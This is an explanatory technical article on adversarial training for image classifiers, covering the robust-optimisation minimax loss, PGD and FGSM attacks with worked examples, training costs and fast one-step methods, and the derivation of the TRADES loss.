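# Adversarial training as a minimax problem: the robust-optimisation loss and TRADES as defences against small-norm perturbations

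## Small perturbations and the game between attacker and defender

Adversarial training teaches classifiers, mostly image classifiers, to give the right answer even after someone has made a small, deliberately harmful change to the input. During training, an attack algorithm searches for a damaging change to each example, and the classifier learns from the altered example with its correct label. This is a minimax problem in which the attacker maximises the classifier's loss and the defender chooses the model's weights to make that maximum as small as possible. The method is of practical interest because classifiers are used for security tasks such as face recognition and malware detection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form. TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in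 2019, uses a different training loss. In the 2025 university lecture *Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang still counted adversarial training among the most successful defences.

### From scores to a loss

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, an image gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax converts these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier predicts "chicken".

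The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. If the model gives an image a probability of 0.69 of showing a chicken and 0.10 of showing a dog, the loss is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The loss approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the right answer and grows without limit as the model becomes confident in a wrong one. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

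Training minimises cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. When a classifier errs, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has probability at most one half and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A loss below log 2 on an example therefore guarantees that the classifier labels it correctly.

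### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The routine succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In a well-known example from MIT lecture notes, adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner.

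The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, so random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixels scaled from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. It classified none correctly after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

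The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one and makes the model give the wrong output. Researchers mostly measure this distance with one of two norms. If δ is the list of changes to an image's pixel values, its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value in the list, and its l-2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The perturbation ball of radius epsilon is the set of all changes whose norm is at most epsilon, and the attacker may use any change in it.

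CIFAR-10, the other dataset common in this field, consists of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The usual limit there is an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255. A standard image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. Mądry and colleagues write the same limit as epsilon = 8 because they use the 0-to-255 scale.

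An l-2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change with an l-2 length of about 1.74. An l-2 ball of that radius also contains the change that moves three values from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, which the l-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear arithmetic is enough to explain how a shift of 3% per pixel can overturn a classification. If a model computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average magnitude *m*, an attacker can shift the sum by epsilon × *m* × *n* by moving every input by epsilon, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The effect on the sum grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than epsilon. For a CIFAR-10 image with epsilon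 at 8/255, the shift is about 96*m*, as much as moving one input of average weight by 96 times its full range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and epsilon. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, a small network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST has a clean accuracy of 98.9% but a robust accuracy of 29% against an l-infinity attack with an epsilon of 0.1.

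Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a different model and hopes they also fool the target. Often at least some of them do. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one small MNIST network fooled another, with layers half as wide, 20% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never fooled it.

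An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues shows how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. The network scored 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under a white-box attack of seven gradient steps at epsilon = 8/255. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy of the network and transferred it, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on unmodified images, and someone who tested only with that attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

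### The saddle-point problem

Mądry and colleagues put the defender's aim into one formula. With the perturbation ball as the set of allowed changes, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for an input and *y* for its true label. 𝔼 is the average over all the input-label pairs the task can produce, which in practice is replaced by an average over the available examples. δ is the change the attacker picks, and the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps it inside the perturbation ball of radius ε. *L* is the loss, normally cross-entropy, on the altered input *x* + δ with the original label *y*. The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the problem of choosing θ to make the average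 of these worst-case losses small.

Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the weights, and can tailor the attack to them. To see why this order matters, suppose the defender chooses between models A and B, and the attacker chooses between lightening and darkening the images. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on lightened images and 2 on darkened ones, and model B has the reverse. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the model that handles that change, and the loss is 0.1. If the attacker moves second, the loss is 2 whichever model the defender picks. Tuning a defence to one known attack solves only the easier problem, where the attacker commits first, whereas the saddle-point problem is to find weights that keep the loss low when the attacker moves second.

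If the worst-case loss on an example is below 0.69, the model classifies that example correctly under every change in the ball, including changes no one yet knows how to find. This is what Mądry and colleagues mean when they call a small adversarial loss a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network. Because the formula averages the loss over examples, a small value for a whole dataset limits the share of examples that can be broken. Every example that some allowed change can break contributes at least 0.69, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 means that at most about one example in ten is breakable. This limit applies only to the examples in the average, and whether the model does as well on new inputs depends on how well it generalises, as with any trained model.

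### Where the formulation came from

Minimax reasoning entered statistics long before neural networks. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, Wald's 1939 paper on statistical decisions defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, which minimise the worst-case expected loss. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) then treated the statistician's problem as a two-player zero-sum game. (How much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games is disputed, according to another MacTutor biography.) Robust optimisation later applied the same idea to engineering and planning problems with imprecise data. The modeller specifies an "uncertainty set" of possible true values for the data and looks for the solution with the best worst case over that set.

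The first adversarial training of neural networks had the more modest aim of improving accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training data and got the test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard penalty on large weights. Their attack was too slow for wide use.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a quick way to compute adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. This single step solves the inner maximisation exactly for a linear model such as logistic regression, but only approximately for a deep network. They trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss after this attack, and on MNIST with epsilon = 0.25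 the error rate on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced it to 86.2%. They already described adversarial training as minimising worst-case error and as learning to play a game against an adversary. But the 17.9% is the error rate against the same one-step attack used in training, and a stronger attack could cause more errors.

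Two papers from November 2015 used this reading as the training objective. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) dropped the loss on clean examples and minimised the sum of worst-case losses over a norm ball, which is the saddle-point problem for a finite set of examples. They also compared this objective with one that Takeru Miyato and colleagues had proposed that year. Like TRADES, Miyato's objective adds to the clean loss a penalty on the gap between the predictions for the clean and altered inputs.

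Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the min-max objective from robust optimisation, using a small ball around each training image as the uncertainty set. They considered the exact inner maximisation intractable, so they replaced it with one gradient step that changes the image to raise the loss, followed by one that changes the weights to lower it. By their estimate, this roughly doubles training time. Mądry and colleagues credit this work but thought its testing too weak. Shaham and colleagues had evaluated only against the one-step attack, and reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7. That cannot be true robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues mainly added a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps,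 and evidence that it handles the inner maximisation well.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a perfect solution covers only perturbations inside the ball. A slight rotation of a photograph can fall outside it, changing many pixels by far more than 8/255 while leaving the picture just as recognisable. According to the tutorial chapter, a model trained against one kind of perturbation will not work well against a completely different kind. One can enlarge the set, for example by training against several norms together, but the set people care about, all the images a human would consider essentially the same, is extremely hard to specify. The ball is used instead largely because it is easy to define and search.

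The other gap is in the inner maximisation. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a deep network at the scale that training requires, so the defender uses the worst perturbation that an attack algorithm finds. The loss at that perturbation is only a lower bound on the true worst case, so a small measured loss may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from many random points and found no sign of much worse perturbations, but they acknowledged that isolated ones could still exist.

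## How projected gradient descent approximates the attacker's best move

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a damaging perturbation by taking small steps that raise the loss and moving back into the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it. It is called descent because optimisation problems are usually written as minimisation, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The attack changes only the input, with the model's weights held fixed.

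### The algorithm

With an l-infinity ball of radius ε, an attack of *K* steps on an image *x* with label *y* runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball by drawing each entry of the perturbation δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run *x* + δ through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value. This takes the same backpropagation procedure that training uses to get the gradient with respect to the weights.
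3. Raise each entry of δ by a fixed step size α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Project δ back onto the ball, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside.
5. Return to the second step until δ has moved *K* times.

In one line, the update is:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_t,\, y))\big)$$

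The attack recomputes the gradient at the current point *x* + δ at each step, so it can change direction as it moves. Projection onto an l-infinity ball is simple because it clips each entry of δ separately. With ε = 8 and α = 2, an entry that moves from 7 to 9 is clipped back to 8. Implementations usually also clip *x* + δ to the valid pixel range. Because the original pixel is already valid, this never enlarges a change, so δ stays inside the ball.

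Each search starts from a random point, so different searches follow different paths. During training, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per image per update, because the next pass over the data would use a new starting point.

### Why the step uses the sign of the gradient

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss at the current point. A small step *s* raises the loss by approximately the sum of *g*ᵢ*s*ᵢ over all the input values. If no entry of *s* may exceed α in size, each term is largest when *s*ᵢ equals α times the sign of *g*ᵢ, which makes the term α|*g*ᵢ|. Because the limit applies to each entry separately, the best step moves all of them by the full α, including those with tiny gradients. The predicted rise in the loss is α‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁ is the l-1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

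An l-2 limit restricts the total length of the step, so a larger change to one entry leaves less room for changes to the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of *g*ᵢ*s*ᵢ is at most the length of *g* times the length of *s*, with equality when the two vectors point the same way. The best step of length α is therefore α*g*/‖*g*‖₂, with a predicted rise in the loss of α‖*g*‖₂. For a gradient of (3, −4) and α = 0.1, the l-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1) and the l-2 step is (0.06, −0.08).

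*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) gives the rest of the l-2 version. The attack starts from a random point in the l-2 ball and takes the normalised gradient step. If the new δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

In both versions, α alone sets how far the attack moves, whereas a raw gradient step would be very short wherever the loss is nearly flat. Mądry and colleagues say they use signs because this makes the step size easier to choose.

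The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is projected gradient descent with one step, no random start and α = ε, so the projection has no effect. One such step is enough to defeat many undefended models. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.1 on a convolutional network for a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

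### A linear example by hand

For example, a classifier with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and no bias term predicts the label +1 when its score, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.2) has the true label +1 and a score of 0.8, so the classifier gets it right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) for a label *y* and a score *s*, which gives 0.371 for this input.

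This example uses ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, and starts from the input itself to keep the numbers simple. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−0.62, 0.31), so the attack lowers the first value and raises the second. Each step lowers the score by 0.2 through the first value and by 0.1 through the second.

| Step | Perturbation | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
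| 1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0.4), clipped to (−0.3, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The third step pushes the score below zero, so the classifier predicts −1. The fourth step would lower the score further, but it leaves the ball, so the projection undoes it. FGSM reaches the same point in a single step of 0.3.

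No attack within the ball can do better, and a short calculation proves it. Call *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) the margin, where *w* is the list of weights and *b* the bias. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct. By the same reasoning as for the sign step, the attacker can lower it by at most ε|*w*ᵢ| through each input, and by all these amounts at once, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

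In the example, ‖*w*‖₁ is 3, so the attack reduces the margin from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.1. The prediction would stay correct for any ε below 0.8/3, or about 0.27. For an l-2 attack, the l-2 norm of the weights replaces the l-1 norm. With ε = 0.3, the margin then falls only to 0.8 − 0.3 × √5, or about 0.13, and the prediction stays correct.

A defender with a linear model therefore needs no attack algorithm, because training can minimise the exact worst-case loss, the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖*w*‖₁ − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*))). Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with ordinary l-1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖*w*‖₁ to the loss. In the adversarial version, the penalty reduces the margin inside the loss, so it fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a large margin, whereas the weight decay penalty does not. They also tested the perturbation on a logistic regression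 that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why deep networks need a search

The linear formula works because the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the ball. In a deep network, the signs can change from one point to the next, and the loss can rise and fall several times within the ball. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, note that mixed-integer programming can compute exactly the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, but only for small problems and certain kinds of network.

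One large step can overshoot the maximum loss, even when the input is a single number. Suppose the loss is 1.6 + 2δ − 10δ² and δ may range from −0.3 to 0.3. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM steps to 0.3. But the loss peaks at δ = 0.1, and the step to 0.3 lowers it from 1.6 to 1.3. PGD with step size α = 0.1 moves to 0.1, where the slope is zero, and stays there at the maximum loss of 1.7.

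Smaller steps do not help if the loss has a higher peak elsewhere in the ball. A search that starts on the slope of a lower peak will normally climb that one and stay there, and more steps may only bring it closer to the top. PGD on deep networks is therefore not guaranteed to converge to the optimal solution as the number of steps grows, contrary to what Goodwin and colleagues state. Random starts give the attack some chance of finding a higher peak.

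If the step size α is large, the attack can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss, and if it is small, the attack may run out of steps before reaching the peak. Liang and colleagues add that the number of steps an attack needs varies from image to image, so no single step limit suits them all.

### The training loop

Adversarial training runs this attack inside the ordinary training procedure, which processes the data in minibatches (small random groups of images). One pass over the whole training set is an epoch. In the pseudocode below, the learning rate η sets the size of each weight update.

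```
for each epoch:
    for each minibatch (x, y):

        # inner maximisation: the weights θ stay fixed
        δ ← uniform random values in [−ε, ε]
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
            δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

        # outer minimisation: δ is now a constant
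        h ← gradient of the mean of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · h
```

The weight update treats δ as constant, although the attack computed it from the current weights and would find a different δ for other weights. Differentiating through the attack would add little, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the gradient therefore doesn't account for how the attack would respond to a change in the weights. They also tried differentiable attacks, which omit the sign function, and found them less effective for training. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies holding δ constant when it is an exact maximiser and the loss is smooth enough.

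PGD only approximates the maximiser, and Liang and colleagues warn that a perturbation far from the worst case can make the weight update misleading. They also observe that people stop the inner search early because every extra step slows training.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A CIFAR-10 pixel can move up to 14 units during the attack, which is more than enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge and almost enough to cross the full width of 16. An MNIST pixel can move only 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one limit cannot reach the other. In their multi-step runs, Goodwin and colleagues set the step size α to 2.5ε/*K*, which lets the attack cross the whole ball whatever the number of steps *K*.

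### What the attack costs

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per minibatch. PGD adds one of each for every attack step, so training with *K* steps takes *K* + 1 of each. With 7 steps, one epoch over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 400,000 single-image forward passes instead of 50,000. With the 40 steps used for MNIST, training takes 41 times as many passes as ordinary training.

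The measured slowdown is slightly smaller than this count predicts. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes ordinarily and 5,418 minutes, almost four days, with 7-step PGD. That is about 7 times as long, rather than 8. Goodwin and colleagues found a similar ratio for l-2 training on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal classes, where ordinary training took 17.7 hours and 7-step training took 127.5 hours.

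### Reusing gradients and taking fewer steps

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by getting the weight and attack gradients from the same backward pass. Backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers to compute the weight gradients, and continuing it to the input gives the attack gradient with almost no extra computation. Their "free" training uses each pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. This gives only one attack step per pass, so the method trains on the same minibatch *m* times in a row. It divides the number of epochs by *m* to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. Each new minibatch starts from the previous one's perturbation.

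With *m* = 8, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10. The model had 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the model trained with 7-step PGD. With *m* = 2, clean accuracy was higher, at 91.45%, but robust accuracy was only 33.92%. The method also cut adversarial training on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, to two days on four GPUs. Earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

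*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) went back to a single FGSM step but started it from a random point in the ball, with a step size of 1.25ε. The method needs two forward and two backward passes per minibatch, so each epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. When Wong, Rice and Kolter started from the clean image instead, the trained model had a robust accuracy of 0% against PGD, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

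Wong and colleagues highlight a CIFAR-10 model that reached 45% robust accuracy after 6 minutes of training, compared with 80 hours for the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues. Much of that gap comes from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs, which speed up any kind of training. With the same shortcuts, 7-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, while their one-step method took 12 minutes and reached 46.06%. The one-step attack therefore made training between five and six times faster but lowered robust accuracy by more than four points, which is hard to reconcile with their description of it as equally effective.

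Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, found a larger gap. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard, fixed set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, 10-step PGD training reached 48.2% and random-start FGSM training reached 41.0%. Hiding a random 30% of the pixels while computing the FGSM step raised the FGSM result to 44.2%, and combining several such tricks raised it to 46.4%.

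### Recent one-step methods

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) chooses the size of the single step by estimating how the loss curves. The weight update already involves a backward pass at the attacked input, and extending that pass to the input gives a second gradient, *g*′, to compare with the gradient *g* from the attack. If the loss is linear along the step, the slope in that direction is the same at both points. A lower slope at the attacked input means that the loss is bending downwards and a long step may overshoot.

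The one-input loss from above, 1.6 + 2δ − 10δ², shows how this leads to a step size. Its slope is 2 at the start and 1 after a trial step of 0.05, so it has fallen by half. Dividing the trial step by the fraction lost gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, exactly the distance to the peak. For an image, SORA measures the slope along the sign direction and uses:

$$\alpha^{*}=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right),\qquad v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

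Here *v* is the share of the slope that remains after the step. If *v* is 1 or more, the loss is not bending downwards and SORA uses the largest allowed step, α_max, which is 2ε. The constant α₀ is 0.02. SORA keeps a running average of *v* and applies the resulting step size to the next minibatch, so it needs no extra passes. It draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for each colour value, to stop the model from adapting to perturbations of one size. SORA clips the altered image to the valid pixel range but not to the ball, so some training perturbations are larger than ε.

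Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other methods on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples. The table shows their results for one network design at ε = 8/255, with pass counts per minibatch.

| Training method | Forward + backward passes | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 1 | 92.94% | 0.00% | 88.20% | 0.47% |
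| Random-start FGSM | 2 + 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| SORA | 2 + 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| 10-step PGD | 11 + 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

(TRADES, whose attacker climbs a different loss, needs one more forward pass than 10-step PGD.)

On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step size has little effect because it stays at its maximum after a few early minibatches. It matters on PathMNIST, where random-start FGSM training fails almost completely. In a separate test on that dataset, removing the adaptive step cut SORA's accuracy against 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Full PGD training is still 15 points more accurate than SORA under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, though it is 7 points less accurate on clean images.

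Pass counts leave out other sources of training time, such as the extra computation in some methods' losses. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured GPU time for more than twenty methods, not including SORA, using the same code, network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights as the final model, took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. A one-step method called LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, took 2,605 seconds and reached 49.99%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET was level with PGD (19.88% against 19.77%) in well under half the time. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's inventors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

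Other one-step methods in the benchmark were less dependable. NuAT, which penalises changes in the model's output around each image, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PGD with weight averaging reached 26.90% on CIFAR-100. ELLE averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs that differed only in their random seed.

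## What the two losses penalise

The attacks described so far search for the change that most raises the cross-entropy with the true label, and training then lowers that cross-entropy. TRADES keeps the projected gradient search, but its loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean input to a penalty on any change in the model's output under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived this loss in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting the robust error into two kinds of failure.

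### Splitting the robust error

A model fails on an input if any perturbation in the ball leads to a wrong answer. The attacker may also change nothing, so every input that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure. The other failures are inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a change of decision. No input belongs to both groups, so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

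The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 37.3%. The boundary error could be higher because a better attack might make the network misclassify more of the images it otherwise gets right.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cut this interval into stripes of width ε, whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of 0, but every input is within ε of another stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation changes its answer, so it has a natural error of 1/2, a boundary error of 0 and a robust error of 1/2.

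A defender could choose how much weight to give each kind of error. But both are counts, which gradient descent can't minimise, so each needs a surrogate loss.

### Calibrated surrogates

The theory behind TRADES covers binary classification, with labels +1 and −1. The model computes a score *f*(*x*) and uses its sign as the predicted label. A surrogate loss φ takes the product of the score and the true label, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

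Lowering a surrogate loss is only useful if it leads to the right decisions. Suppose that a share η of the inputs identical to *x* have the label +1. If η is above one half, the best guess is +1. Let *H*(η) be the lowest average loss that any score can achieve on these inputs, and *H*⁻(η) the lowest that a score can achieve without having the sign of the best guess. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if *H*⁻(η) is strictly greater than *H*(η) whenever η differs from one half, which means that a score that leads to the wrong decision can never achieve the lowest average loss.

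The logistic loss passes this test. With base-2 logarithms and η = 0.8, the average loss is lowest at a score of ln 4, or about 1.39, where it is 0.72. Among scores that are not positive, the lowest average loss is 1, at a score of 0. The wrong decision therefore raises the average loss by at least 0.28.

The ψ-transform turns such gaps into a bound on errors. For the logistic loss, ψ(θ) is the gap when the better guess's probability of being right exceeds the worse one's by θ. Here θ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and ψ(0.6) = 0.28. In general, ψ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds the gap. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a classifier's excess natural error is at most ψ⁻¹ of its excess surrogate loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value any classifier could reach.

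How much this guarantees depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the product of score and label, or zero if that is negative, ψ(θ) is simply θ, so an excess loss of 0.05 limits the excess error to 5 percentage points. For the logistic loss, the bound at the same excess loss is 26 points.

### The two theorems

Zhang and colleagues combined this result with the error identity. Write 𝓡 for an average over all inputs, with a star for the lowest value any classifier can reach. Their Theorem 3.1 is:

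$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X+\delta)/\lambda\big)$$

The left side is the model's robust error minus the best possible natural error. The first term on the right, the only one containing the label, uses the surrogate loss on clean inputs to bound the excess natural error. The second term bounds the boundary error.

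The second term is derived in two steps. Boundary error counts correctly classified inputs near a change of decision. The first step drops the requirement of correct classification, which can only increase the count. The second replaces the count with the surrogate loss. If a perturbation changes the decision, the scores of the original and perturbed inputs have opposite signs, so their product is negative, and the usual surrogate losses are at least 1 for negative values. Dividing the product by a positive λ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every positive λ.

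Because the bound drops the condition that the input be correctly classified, it counts a misclassified input near the boundary twice, once as a natural error and once as an unstable output.

Theorem 3.2 is the basis for calling the bound tight. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any θ between 0 and 1, there is a data distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the excess robust error, the left-hand side of the bound, equals θ and the bound is arbitrarily close to exact. The theorem also requires that φ tend to zero for large positive arguments, as it does for the hinge and logistic losses.

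The bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that no smaller bound of the same form holds for every distribution. For a given model and dataset, it may still be far too high. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, describes the bounds as the tightest over all distributions, which is easy to misread as a claim that they are tight for each distribution.

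The proof also uses a very special example, with two possible inputs, both at least as likely to be positive as negative, and a classifier that always outputs "negative". This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all of the excess error is natural error. A small enough λ makes the second term of the bound almost zero too. The example therefore confirms that the 2006 result is tight, but it doesn't test the new term on a model that an attacker can fool.

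Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on such models. They trained small networks with the hinge loss to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, at ε = 0.1. They then computed both sides of the bound on test images, using PGD to approximate the maximum. For four values of λ, the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice that error.

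"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" also argues that the robust-optimisation loss may be a loose bound on the robust error in complex problems, though neither bound is always tighter. Suppose we use the hinge loss with λ = 1, the lowest achievable loss is zero, and the attacker can move any score by up to 0.9. A correctly classified input with a score of 0.8 adds 1.1 to the robust-optimisation bound and 1.28 to the TRADES bound. A misclassified input with a score of −3 adds 4.9 to the robust-optimisation bound and 4.0 to the TRADES bound. Each input counts as one robust error, so a perfectly tight bound would add 1 for each.

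### From the bound to the algorithm

In practice, TRADES trains on a different formula. Let *p* be the list of class probabilities that the model outputs for the clean input, *q* the list for the attacked input, and *y* the true class. For each example, the loss is:

$$-\ln p_y+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

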